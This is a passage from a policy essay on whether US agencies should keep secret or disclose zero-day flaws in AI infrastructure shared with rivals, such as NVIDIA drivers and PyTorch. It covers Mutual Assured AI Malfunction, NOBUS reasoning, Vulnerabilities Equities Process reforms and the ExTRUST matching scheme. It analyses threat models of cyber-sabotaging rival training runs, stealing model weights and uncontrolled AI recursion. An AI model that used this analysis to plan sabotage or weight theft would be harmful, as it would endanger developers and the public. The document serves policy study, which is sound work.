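This is good evidence that American restraint would not lead to Chinese restraint. It is weaker evidence for keeping a particular flaw, because the comparison with disarmament fails. Reporting a driver flaw, unlike scrapping a missile, also takes that flaw away from any rival who holds it, at least on machines whose owners install the fix. DeSombre Bernsen herself recommends "burning" some capabilities held by malicious actors, which means exposing them so that they stop working. The argument from competition is strongest for flaws that China probably does not have,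 but it gives an agency no way to identify them.

### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of such AI might develop new weapons quickly enough to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent. Its rivals, they argue, could not rely on a promise that it would never do so, and would see its AI project as a threat to their survival.

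They argue that the most likely way to reach that point is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. This might give one state an overwhelming lead. It might also produce a system that nobody controls, which would endanger the state's allies as well as its enemies. Until then, large AI projects are vulnerable because they depend on enormous data centres and fragile supply chains, and most laboratories have lax security. Capable states will therefore threaten to disrupt these projects, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and keeping physical strikes as a last resort.

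The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation after an attack, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

Critics have questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. That is a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence, so the threat is worth less to the agency deciding whether to keep a flaw.

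David Abecassis raised a different objection, that a recursion might take only days or weeks and leave other states no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. On whether to retain flaws, the objection supports preparing early, because an agency that waited for a recursion to begin before looking for a flaw in the rival's cluster could be too late even on the slower timetable.

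### What the threat requires

The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* implies some requirements, though the paper does not set out a plan for breaking into a training cluster. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual sabotage threats would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to disrupt it.

An agency may need to read a rival's internal experiments or monitor its servers to see whether it has begun a recursion. To disrupt the work, the agency needs a method it has tested on the same hardware and software. In both cases, it must first get into the network, learn which machines matter, build an exploit for the versions they run, and stay hidden, perhaps for years. If the rival learns of the flaw at any point, it can install a fix.

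Hendrycks and Khoja expect military cyber units to do this kind of work anyway. They say that preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is part of such units' job "even in low-stakes situations". They do not say that the work requires zero-days, and much of it may not. According to DeSombre Bernsen's study, however, an intelligence service will probably need zero-days or other custom tools to enter hard targets in general, and a well-defended AI laboratory would be such a target. The GPU driver flaw could then provide part of the access.

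Deterrence also requires the rival to believe the threat, but an agency cannot prove that it holds a driver flaw without helping the rival to find it. The agency would instead have to suggest a general ability to get into the rival's systems, and Hendrycks and Khoja do argue that ambiguity can help deterrence. That ability cannot depend on one flaw, since NVIDIA might fix that flaw in its next routine update. The agency would want several, preferably in different layers of the stack, and each would add to the exposure of developers at home. The sabotage argument therefore requires keeping more flaws than Joyce's argument about gathering intelligence, which could justify keeping a single flaw for a single target.

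Other writers on AI and security supply further arguments that a defender of retention could use:

- **Avoiding missile strikes.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would rest on ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper offers this as a criticism of MAIM. A defender of retention could turn it around and say that a kept flaw preserves a less violent option.
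- **Planning against military targets.** *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that train and serve military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, and expects threats to them from cyberattacks and flaws in the supply chain. Its own concern in that passage is to counter such threats.
- **Answering an attack.** *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, and considers its absence a significant gap. The responses it names are sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A cyberattack on the thief's own AI servers would be an extension of that idea.

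More radically, Hendrycks and Khoja's essay also favours keeping rival superintelligence projects "visible and vulnerable to each other", and warns against protecting a project so heavily that others see it as an escalation. The essay does not apply this idea to flaws in shared components, but one could infer that a flaw in a shared driver is useful because it leaves both sides open to sabotage. That reasoning would not support keeping a secret flaw that only one government knows about, and a flaw that let criminals copy model weights would not make either government more cautious.

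### Nobody but us

American signals intelligence agencies use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for the judgement that only their own side can find or use a flaw. As long as that judgement is correct, keeping the flaw secret does not harm domestic developers. The charter does not use the term, but it includes the questions of what access an attacker would need and how likely others are to discover the flaw. Anyone making a NOBUS claim has to answer both.

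An agency could argue on several grounds for keeping a flaw in an AI component secret. These grounds all extend the general argument for secrecy, and none comes from a documented case.

Some flaws might appear only when thousands of accelerators exchange data, or only on a rack-scale system that costs millions of dollars. An amateur could not reproduce them, but a foreign government or a large AI developer could, and those are the groups that most concern a domestic laboratory worried about theft of its model weights. If a cloud company rents out the same equipment, even a small team might get enough time on it to find the flaws.

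An exploit might depend on secret knowledge, such as a cryptographic key or design documents for closed firmware. A key gives stronger protection than design documents, because a patient team can reverse engineer much of what the documents describe but would not find the key by studying the firmware. Either advantage ends if someone else steals the secret.

A flaw might be usable only by someone already inside an isolated network. Such a flaw is NOBUS ("nobody but us") only if foreign services lack access to domestic developers' networks. The agency may have spent years getting into a rival's network, but that access is evidence only of the flaw's value, not of whether foreign services have got into networks at home.

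A government with early use of the best AI models might find flaws that nobody else can find yet. The Next Web describes Chinese laboratories as months behind American ones in this ability and catching up. Such an advantage would last for months, so an annual review would come too late to catch its end.

The GPU driver flaw does badly on most of these grounds because the driver is widely used and cloud customers already have the access that the exploit requires. A flaw in the firmware of a very large training system would do much better if exploiting it required a signing key. So would a flaw in a component that only the rival uses, though the agency would not need NOBUS in that case because it would have no exposed developers to protect.

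DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can "almost never be sure" that a capability is unique. Sellers may supply the same exploit to several customers, and different researchers increasingly find the same flaws. Customers also prefer complete chains that combine several flaws, so one shared link can compromise the whole chain. An agency that found the flaw itself does not have to worry about a seller supplying it to others, but other people may still find it. NOBUS is best understood as an estimate that holds only for a limited time, and the government has never published a record of how accurate its past estimates were.

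### The American shift toward offence

American policy in 2025 and 2026 made the operational argument more prominent. DeSombre Bernsen quotes Alexei Bulazel, the senior cyber official on the National Security Council, as saying of American offensive power that "we need to stop being afraid to use it". The administration also sped up a reorganisation of Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, so that it could work more closely with private companies.

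The White House released a national cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), the seven-page document sets six priorities, including "shaping adversary behavior" and promoting AI innovation, and includes incentives for companies to disrupt adversary networks. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* interpreted the strategy as making offensive operations a routine tool of statecraft, and traced the change to Cyber Command's policy of continuous competition since 2018, which both parties had followed in office.

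The government has also talked more openly about using these powers. GovConWire relayed reports that officials had suggested American cyber operations cut the power in Caracas during the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and that Cyber Command was among the first to act in the war with Iran. According to AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action Plan*, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told senators in April that its forthcoming strategy had one objective, "the most capable, lethal and agile cyber force in the world". In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a plan emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

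President Trump went further on 12 August, when he signed a memorandum that lets vetted private companies conduct offensive cyber operations abroad. Two officials must approve each operation, and each company must post a bond of at least $1 million, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research. The programme targets foreign criminal groups but not hackers directed by a state (Stanciuc, 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*), so it gives no company permission to attack a rival government's AI project. By mid-October the administration was choosing people to run the programme but had not settled how to pay the companies or protect them legally (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*).

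The most direct link with AI is also the least certain. The Next Web, repeating a TechTimes report, said that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that unnamed sources thought the agency could use it against networks in countries including China and Iran. The report concerns AI as a tool for finding and exploiting flaws, and does not identify AI developers as the targets.

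None of these accounts describes a change to the charter's preference for disclosure. But a government that plans more operations will want more ways into foreign systems, and officials who speak for those operations will have more to say when the review board considers a flaw's value.

The demand for zero-days may grow more slowly than the number of operations. The Dartmouth participants said that many operations succeed with stolen passwords or an opponent's mistakes, although some missions will always need rare exploits. Cyber Command's budget for "cyber weapon payloads" was $160.75 million in fiscal 2025 and is estimated at $98.6 million for 2026, but this is just one budget line, and the command also buys exploits in other ways. CFR, the American foreign-policy research group, doubted whether Cyber Command could support a war while running more campaigns of its own.

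### The facts the case depends on

Whether an agency should keep a particular flaw in an AI component depends on facts that it can often only estimate:

- The rival runs the affected version on machines that matter. A flaw in its office computers might help the agency get in, but would not show that it could watch or stop a training run.
- The agency has no cheaper way to the same end, such as a stolen password, an n-day or an interface that the rival forgot to close.
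- Nobody else finds the flaw while the agency keeps it, or anyone who does still cannot use it against developers at home.
- The flaw and its exploit stay secret, even after the agency has used them on a rival's network and given the rival a chance to capture them.
- Developers at home are already hard to attack through the flaw, or the government can protect them without alerting the rival.
- The flaw still works when the agency needs it, and using it achieves something important. For sabotage, that means delaying the rival's project by long enough to matter.

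A flaw kept for spying can gradually make up for the drawbacks of keeping it, because the agency learns something each time it uses the access. A flaw kept for sabotage might sit unused for years while developers at home remained exposed, and the agency would not test the sixth of these facts until it used the flaw.

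## The case for disclosing flaws in AI components, and proposals to change the rules

The case for disclosure starts with those exposed developers. American officials have long accepted that keeping flaws secret has a cost at home. In 2017, Neil Jenkins of the Department of Homeland Security said that building up a stockpile was "not within our national interest", according to IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*, though he added that the government needed to keep some flaws. For a component like the GPU driver, the argument for disclosure has six premises:

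1. The same driver runs on both sides, so a flaw kept for use against the rival is also a flaw in clusters at home.
2. A hostile service may find, buy or steal the flaw while the agency is keeping it.
3. That service could use the flaw to help copy the weights of a leading model.
4. The side with the more valuable models loses more from such a theft.
5. Nobody can recall a stolen model.
6. Once the vendor knows of the flaw, developers at home will get a fix soon enough to matter.

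If these premises hold, the leading side has more to lose than its rival from leaving the flaw open, and only an unusually valuable operation could justify the risk.

### Why the leading side has more to lose

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the home country would lose $10 billion if its best model were stolen, and that the rival would lose $2 billion if its own were. Each year, a hostile service has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining the driver flaw and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of using it to steal the model. The home country's expected loss from keeping the flaw secret is 0.05 × 0.10 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. A rival government that kept the same flaw secret at the same odds would have an expected loss of $10 million a year.

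The comparison between the two countries shows that the leading side gains more when a shared flaw is fixed, because the fix protects both sides' models and the leading side has more to protect. The government of the side that is behind has the opposite incentive, so the leading side cannot expect it to report shared flaws. The comparison does not settle the agency's decision, however, because early warning that the rival was about to overtake might be worth an expected loss of $50 million.

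Theft of weights also differs from most other data theft because the victim cannot make what was stolen useless. A bank can cancel a stolen card and a company can change a stolen password, but a developer that patches the driver the day after losing its weights cannot stop the thief from running the model, retraining it to remove its safeguards or passing it on. The developer still has its own copy, so it loses its lead rather than the model, and that loss shrinks as newer models appear. Even so, wrongly keeping a flaw secret is harder for the agency to reverse than wrongly disclosing one, because it may find another flaw but cannot undo a theft.

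An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), listed 38 ways to attack the weights, including the use of zero-days, and defined five levels of security for protecting them. A developer at the highest level could probably withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. RAND expected that level to take years of work and help from national security agencies. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. The changes did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

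The agency could also use RAND's long list to argue that fixing the driver flaw might hardly change the odds of theft, because a service that can bribe an employee or steal an administrator's password may not need the flaw. This argument is strongest for a poorly protected laboratory. As a laboratory closes the easier routes, each remaining flaw matters more, and a flaw in the driver could become one of the few ways in. If laboratories need an intelligence agency's help to reach the highest security level, the agency could also end up in the awkward position of advising a company on how to protect its servers while keeping a flaw in their drivers secret from it.

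### Too many flaws to review one at a time

The American process considers each flaw separately, which was manageable when there were few. Michael Daniel said in 2016 that the government had stockpiled far fewer flaws than people imagined, and Jason Healey's research around then suggested that the NSA held only a few dozen. That both men had described a small stockpile gives weight to their recent warning of an "AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities".

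Published figures already show a surge in the number of flaws being found. Microsoft's update for September 2026 fixed a record 972 or so, according to a report that Schneier (2026) quoted. That is about 25 times as many as American agencies disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found decades-old zero-days in production code. If American agencies used such tools to find 1,000 new flaws a year and disagreed about a tenth of them, the review board would have to settle eight or nine disputes at each monthly meeting.

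Melissa Hathaway, who led cybersecurity initiatives under Presidents Bush and Obama, argues in *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI* that AI has upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, in a software industry that for decades put speed ahead of security. Schneier (2026) reprinted the article's abstract in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. The United States and China are both developing AI tools for finding flaws, and Hathaway sees growing tension between those who want to use them for attack and those who want to use them for defence. She says disclosure can no longer be "a reactive or fragmented process". She calls for governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency responders to act urgently to coordinate patching on a large scale, and to invest in automated repair before adversaries exploit the backlog of unfixed flaws.

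Hathaway's emphasis on repair matters because a report protects nobody until someone acts on it. By Anthropic's count at one point in 2026, it had reported 2,300 flaws to 392 open-source projects and knew of patches for 421 of those flaws. NVIDIA has a paid security team for its driver, but an agency that reported a flaw in a small open-source tool might be adding to a long queue of reports.

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, goes further and concludes that keeping a report confidential while maintainers prepare a fix matters much less than it did. He used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, and taught its new members to treat reports of flaws as a favor from the finder. He now thinks that AI models are as good as almost any security researcher and that anyone, including an attacker, can run them. If he is right, a flaw that an agency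 keeps secret may not stay exclusive for long.

It also suggests that one more report is worth less to maintainers, who already have more reports than they can check. But a government report could be an exception. Valsorda says the hard part is now working out which findings are real, and that outsiders can help only if maintainers already trust them. An agency that has built a working exploit has already confirmed that the flaw is real. If NVIDIA trusted the agency, a report on the driver flaw could go straight to the engineers who would fix it.

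People who want to keep more flaws secret have a different complaint about separate reviews. In *A 2020 Look at the Vulnerability Equities Process*, former NSA security scientist Dave Aitel calls reviewing flaws one by one the process's "original sin" (Aitel, 2020). An exploit usually combines several flaws, so the value and danger of each depend on the others. Disclosure can also affect flaws that the board is not considering. Aitel gives the example of a flaw in the 3D graphics code of a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Once the vendor learns of the flaw, it and outside researchers will look for more in the same code, and may find ones that the government is using.

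Reporting one flaw in the GPU driver might likewise lead researchers to five more, which would hurt the agency but help every laboratory that uses the driver. Aitel's observation is therefore a reason to consider related flaws together, whichever way the decision goes. His own proposal favours operators. For fast-moving missions, he would approve the use of flaws in advance and review it afterwards, so an agency could use the driver flaw before anyone had represented the interests of domestic developers.

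### Aitel and Tait's objection

Aitel had made a broader attack on the process four years earlier with Matt Tait, a former security specialist at GCHQ. In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016), they argue that the process rests on a misunderstanding of how operators use flaws. An operation needs much more than the flaw itself, including a reliable exploit that gets past modern defences, which few people have the skill to build. They estimate that it takes about two years to put a new flaw to full use, and they call proposals to let agencies use a flaw briefly and then report it "mindbogglingly terrible".

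They also argue that reporting a flaw after using it can expose past operations. A careful target may record all the traffic on its network. When the vendor fixes the flaw, security companies publish a signature, a pattern that identifies attempts to exploit it. The target can then search its old recordings for that pattern, find which machines the intruder entered and remove the spying software. The agency may not realise for a long time that it has lost its access. In the GPU driver case, the exploit runs on the server itself, so the network recordings might show less. But the agency would still have had to send its program to the server, and a rival that had kept enough records could look for it.

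Aitel and Tait argue that the benefits of disclosure do not justify these drawbacks. They see no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese operators use the same flaws as American ones, and they note that most breaches in the United States do not involve zero-days. Reporting flaws one at a time also does little to make a vendor write safer code. They would rather set priorities by goal, for example by giving the Defense Department first claim on flaws in anything commonly used in Iran.

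Mailyn Fidler, replying in Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs*, agreed that disclosure could reveal sources and methods and that companies sometimes fail to patch. But she argued that intelligence agencies' needs could not be the only test, because a flaw kept secret can harm Americans who were never the target. American law already limits what agencies may do with information about Americans collected during foreign intelligence work, even when those limits are inconvenient. In her view, the process would lose its purpose if the government disclosed flaws only when doing so suited its strategy.

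Fidler also criticised Aitel and Tait's suggestion of giving vendors hundreds of flaws at once. She argued that officials who reviewed flaws in batches might examine each one less carefully, and that the NSA might not hold enough flaws for a batch. In a second reply, *A Response to “The Tech”*, she agreed with Tait that the process could not fix every weakness in cybersecurity. She saw that as a reason to pursue other measures as well, and thought the government should still be accountable for the flaws it kept secret.

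One of Fidler's examples is weaker than the rest of her argument. She said that by June 2010 others were independently exploiting a Windows flaw used by Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. But the malware that researchers found that month was Stuxnet itself, so the discovery did not show that anyone else had found the flaw.

Aitel and Tait's practical points are more persuasive than their conclusion. They accept that some flaws are too dangerous to keep secret, such as one in software that Americans use often and adversaries rarely do. The GPU driver is common on both sides, so it falls into the middle ground where they say the questions become subjective. They also estimate that putting a flaw to full use takes two years, but NVIDIA fixes so many flaws in its display driver at a time that one kept secret may not last that long.

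### Changing who decides

Most published reform proposals would change who takes part in the decision and who checks it afterwards. The American process is executive branch policy, so a president can rewrite it without Congress. In 2017 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the PATCH Act, a bill to put the review board into law. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021), a memo for the think tank Third Way, supports a narrower law. *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Willcockson, 2021) also calls for a statute, and wants specialists in finding and reporting flaws to design the process. *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Gaudion, 2021) favors an executive order.

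| Proposal | Main changes | Effect on the GPU driver case |
|---|---|---|
| PATCH Act bill | Puts the board into law, requires a public version of its annual report, and has Homeland Security tell vendors about flaws | Homeland Security, and not the agency that found the flaw, would contact NVIDIA. The Energy Department would have no guaranteed permanent seat. |
| Willcockson | Makes disclosure to the vendor the legal default and gives more detail about the measures used to justify secrecy | The agency would have to meet a legal standard to keep the flaw. If it failed, it would tell NVIDIA but not the public. |
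| Gaudion | Moves the secretariat from the NSA to CISA, gives industry a voice, and adds outside audits | Someone from industry could explain how AI clusters depend on the driver. An inspector general could check how agencies chose which flaws to submit. |
| Kenway and Garcia | Moves the secretariat to the Office of the National Cyber Director, adds members who represent privacy interests, and bans secrecy agreements with sellers of flaws | A company that sold the flaw to the agency could no longer prevent a report to NVIDIA. |

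Under any of these proposals, the government could still keep the driver flaw secret, but the agency would have to persuade more people and would be more likely to have to explain itself later. Gaudion, for example, proposes that the annual report to Congress state how many flaws the government kept, for what purposes and for how long, which would show whether keeping flaws secret was rare.

Gaudion fears that putting the rules into law would leave them outdated as technology and the market for flaws developed. Kenway and Garcia would address this by putting the board, its reports and its funding into law and leaving the detailed criteria to the White House. Rapid progress in AI makes Gaudion's concern more serious, but an executive order is easier to undo, since a president who wanted more offensive operations could withdraw it.

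An industry representative would fill a gap in the board's expertise but would be in a difficult position. A laboratory employee who learned about the driver flaw would know that the laboratory's own servers were vulnerable and would have to keep quiet. A former employee or an independent specialist in large clusters could provide much of the same knowledge with less conflict of interest.

Kenway and Garcia point out that some companies sell access to a system, or the data inside it, without revealing the flaw they used. Banning secrecy agreements, or otherwise tightening the rules on buying flaws, could push agencies towards these services. The board would then have nothing to review, as with the FBI's San Bernardino purchase.

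### Time limits and a stronger presumption

A deadline can limit how long the government takes to tell the vendor about a flaw it has decided to disclose, or how long it can keep a flaw secret. Kenway and Garcia propose that the government tell the vendor within 14 business days of a decision to disclose, or within 48 hours if criminals or foreign states are already exploiting the flaw. The charter's present target is a nonbinding seven business days. A binding deadline would prevent a long delay after the board had decided to tell NVIDIA, but it would not help domestic developers if the board decided to keep the flaw secret.

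A limit on retention would protect them more. Gaudion notes that think tanks and companies have asked governments to shorten the time they keep flaws and the intervals between reviews. Under a firm one-year limit, NVIDIA would learn of the driver flaw after a year, whatever the agency was doing with it. If Aitel and Tait's estimate still holds, the agency would lose the flaw about halfway through preparing it for full use. It might also rush into an operation before the deadline. A review every three months would be less drastic, since the board could still renew its permission. But the board would have to consider new facts sooner, such as the release of an AI model that could find the same flaw.

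Another possibility is a stronger presumption of disclosure for components that many AI developers share. The charter already favours disclosure for all products, so a special rule would have to go further. It could list the main drivers, frameworks and schedulers, and require a cabinet member to approve any decision to keep a flaw in one of them secret. The agency would then have to tell NVIDIA about the driver flaw unless it could persuade the cabinet member that it had an exceptional use for the flaw.

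This rule fits the argument from unequal losses better than a time limit does, because it applies where the leading side is most exposed. It would also encourage agencies to look for flaws in products that only the rival uses, such as the firmware of a Chinese accelerator with no customers in the agencies' own country. The list would be hard to draw up. A count of users would miss the specialised software in the largest training clusters, and officials would need to update the list as developers changed their tools.

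### Finding the flaws that both states hold

All these reforms bind only the government that adopts them. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that rival states could use together to find out which flaws more than one of them holds, without revealing the rest. *EXTRUST* assumes that a state knows its secret flaws endanger its own systems, and that it will be more willing to give up a flaw that another state also has, since the flaw may no longer work as intended.

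For the system, called ExTRUST, to work, two states must describe the same flaw identically. Each description gives the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the function (the piece of code) that contains the error. A computer then turns the description into a hash, a fixed-length code that looks random but is always the same for the same description.

The simplest approach would be for the states to put their hashes in a shared record and look for duplicates. Reinhold and colleagues built a version of this on a private blockchain, a record that every participant holds and none can secretly alter. They found a serious problem, which is that a state can guess descriptions, hash them and check them against its own copy of the record without anyone noticing. NVIDIA's driver would be an easy target because the function names in its open kernel modules are public. If those modules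 had 50,000 functions and there were 1,000 types of weakness, an ordinary computer could try all 50 million combinations for each version of the driver in minutes.

The improved version never puts the hashes in a shared record. It uses secure multi-party computation, a set of techniques that let several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own data hidden. For the United States and China, it would work like this:

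1. Each state describes and hashes the flaws it is willing to enter, and sorts its list.
2. The two states run a short secure calculation to find the length of the longer list. The state with the shorter list adds random dummy entries until the lengths match, which hides how many flaws it has entered.
3. Each state attaches two secret keys to every entry. One key means "match" and the other means "no match".
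4. The states run a joint calculation that compares the lists in protected form. It also checks that each list is in order, and a state can stop if the other has broken that rule.
5. For each entry, the calculation releases the "match" key if the other state entered the same flaw, and the "no match" key if it did not. Both states see the released keys, but only the state that made a key knows what it means and which flaw it belongs to.
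6. A state that finds a match decides for itself whether to tell the vendor.

Suppose the American agency enters the GPU driver flaw with 9052 as its "match" key and 4417 as its "no match" key. If 9052 appears, the agency knows China has entered the flaw too. If 4417 appears, China sees only a meaningless number. With three or more states, a match would not reveal which of the others held the flaw.

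The designers assume that states will try to cheat, and the calculation protects an honest state's entries even if all the others cheat. They rejected a simpler design based on secure areas inside ordinary processors, because each state would have to trust the country that made the chips. They also prefer a system that misses some matches to one that reports false ones, since a false match could lead a state to give up a flaw that nobody else had. As a result, two states that described the driver flaw slightly differently would never learn that they shared it.

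ExTRUST cannot force a state to enter every flaw it knows about. If China left the driver flaw off its list, the American agency would see "no match" and might wrongly conclude that its secret was safe. A state could also enter a guess. A match would then reveal a flaw the state had not found, though it would also warn the flaw's real holder. Even an honest match could be dangerous for a while, because each side would know that the other might report the flaw at any moment and would have a reason to use it before NVIDIA could release a fix.

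## How much of the stack rival developers really share

The argument for disclosure and a system like ExTRUST both depend on rival developers running the same products, and in much of the AI stack they do. American, allied and Chinese developers all use Linux, most use PyTorch, and several leading Chinese developers still appear to train on NVIDIA's chips. But Chinese developers are also moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, which have their own firmware and drivers, and a flaw in those would do little harm to American developers.

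### Accelerators

In the first half of 2026, NVIDIA shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China, or 34 per cent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports these figures from the research firm IDC. Four smaller Chinese suppliers, including Alibaba's chip company T-Head, together had another 19 per cent. NVIDIA's share was about 95 per cent before American export controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

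Chinese clusters have changed less than new shipments suggest, because data centres keep their chips for years. IDC's figures imply that NVIDIA shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2025, while Huawei shipped a little over 300,000. The totals for both half-years are about 1.9 million for NVIDIA and 0.9 million for Huawei, not counting older chips.

Chinese developers have also switched to Chinese chips sooner for inference (running a finished model) than for training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with the much more complex work of training. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, described the same split a month later.

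The most detailed public evidence about training comes from the weights of published models. When a training run begins, software fills the new model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of that pattern survive in the finished weights. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis, Will DePue searched published Chinese models for these traces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which require an American licence for export to China. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched the older Hopper generation. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on a different type of chip, had no NVIDIA trace.

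DePue's method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But it identifies the chip that created a model's starting values, which only suggests that the developer trained the model on the same kind of chip. Specially configured AMD hardware could in principle leave the same traces. DePue ruled that out for one of the six models and thought it very unlikely for the others.

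If he is right, NVIDIA's market share is a poor guide to whether a flaw in its driver would affect a rival's most important training run. He estimates that each of these runs needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Even 3,000 chips is less than half a per cent of what NVIDIA shipped in China in six months, so NVIDIA's share could fall much further while leading developers kept training on its chips.

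The traces do not show where the chips were, and some may have been outside China. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. The owner of a rented data centre may install the drivers and serve other customers on the same equipment. An agency that kept a driver flaw secret to use against a Chinese developer there would also leave those customers exposed, and some could be from the agency's own country or an ally's.

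American developers do not all use the same chips either. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. Among allied developers, France's Mistral said in December 2025 that it had trained its Mistral Large 3 model on 3,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The GPU driver flaw would therefore threaten most of these companies, but it would pose much less of a threat to Google's largest training runs.

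### Software tied to one kind of chip

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips, and CANN is Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips. According to Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, CANN has its own runtime, library of mathematical operations, compiler and software for passing data between chips. A coding error in one of NVIDIA's libraries would not normally exist in Huawei's.

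Until recently this difference hardly mattered, because Chinese developers relied almost exclusively on CUDA, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). DeepSeek's April technical report on its V4 models was the company's first to include tests of a method on both NVIDIA and Ascend hardware. At the end of September it released Ascend versions of six of its core tools. Shan and Patel, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software and chips by 2028, or even 2027. In December the company published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend and said the system was already handling significant traffic (Techkoll, *Deepseek öppnar koden för att köra V4.1 Flash på Huaweis Ascend-chip*, 2026, in Swedish).

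DeepSeek thus seems to train largely on NVIDIA's chips while serving some of its users on Huawei's Ascend chips. An agency that wanted to read users' questions might be able to exploit a flaw in the Ascend software, and keeping that flaw secret would expose almost no one in the agency's own country. To watch or disrupt the training of DeepSeek's next model, the agency would more likely need a flaw in something that domestic developers also use.

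Other Chinese groups have gone further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes additional training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Ascend system. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that interprets and generates images, was trained, tested and served entirely on Ascend. These projects show that training without NVIDIA hardware is possible, but not that China's leading developers have stopped using it for their largest runs.

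### Frameworks and serving software

Developers can change chips without changing frameworks. The Intern Lumina developers kept PyTorch and loaded a Huawei adapter that redirects its CUDA instructions to the Ascend runtime, so they did not have to rewrite every mention of CUDA in the model's files. They did have to rebuild some specialised routines that existed only for GPUs. A flaw in PyTorch's common code could therefore affect developers on either kind of chip. One example is CVE-2025-32434, the bypass of PyTorch's restricted loading mode, because that mode is part of the framework, not the adapter.

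Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore. According to *AcOrch* (2026), Ascend chips work with PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, and published tests have found them faster with MindSpore. A developer that moved fully to MindSpore would no longer share PyTorch's flaws, but the recent Ascend projects suggest that many developers prefer to keep the tools their researchers already know.

Public instructions for running a model can make the overlap in serving software look larger than it is. DeepSeek has its own serving system, built around its own kernels (small programs that run directly on the chip), as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains. The model's download page has instructions for running it in vLLM and SGLang, but these are for outsiders. NVIDIA says both programs supported DeepSeek's V4 models on its chips from the day of release. A flaw in vLLM could therefore affect many companies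 that rent out DeepSeek's models and still be useless against DeepSeek itself.

Code also travels from China to the United States. DeepSeek publishes many of its kernels, and vLLM and SGLang use some of them. An American company that runs either program may be running Chinese code, so the two sides can share a flaw that began in China.

### Orchestration and operating systems

There is less public evidence about orchestration, and it is often older. OpenAI described a Kubernetes cluster of 7,500 machines in 2021, and ByteDance's 2024 paper on its MegaScale training system mentions a customised version of Kubernetes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with its own scheduler, according to its 2024 report. Ray has users on both sides. None of this shows which versions run on the most valuable clusters today.

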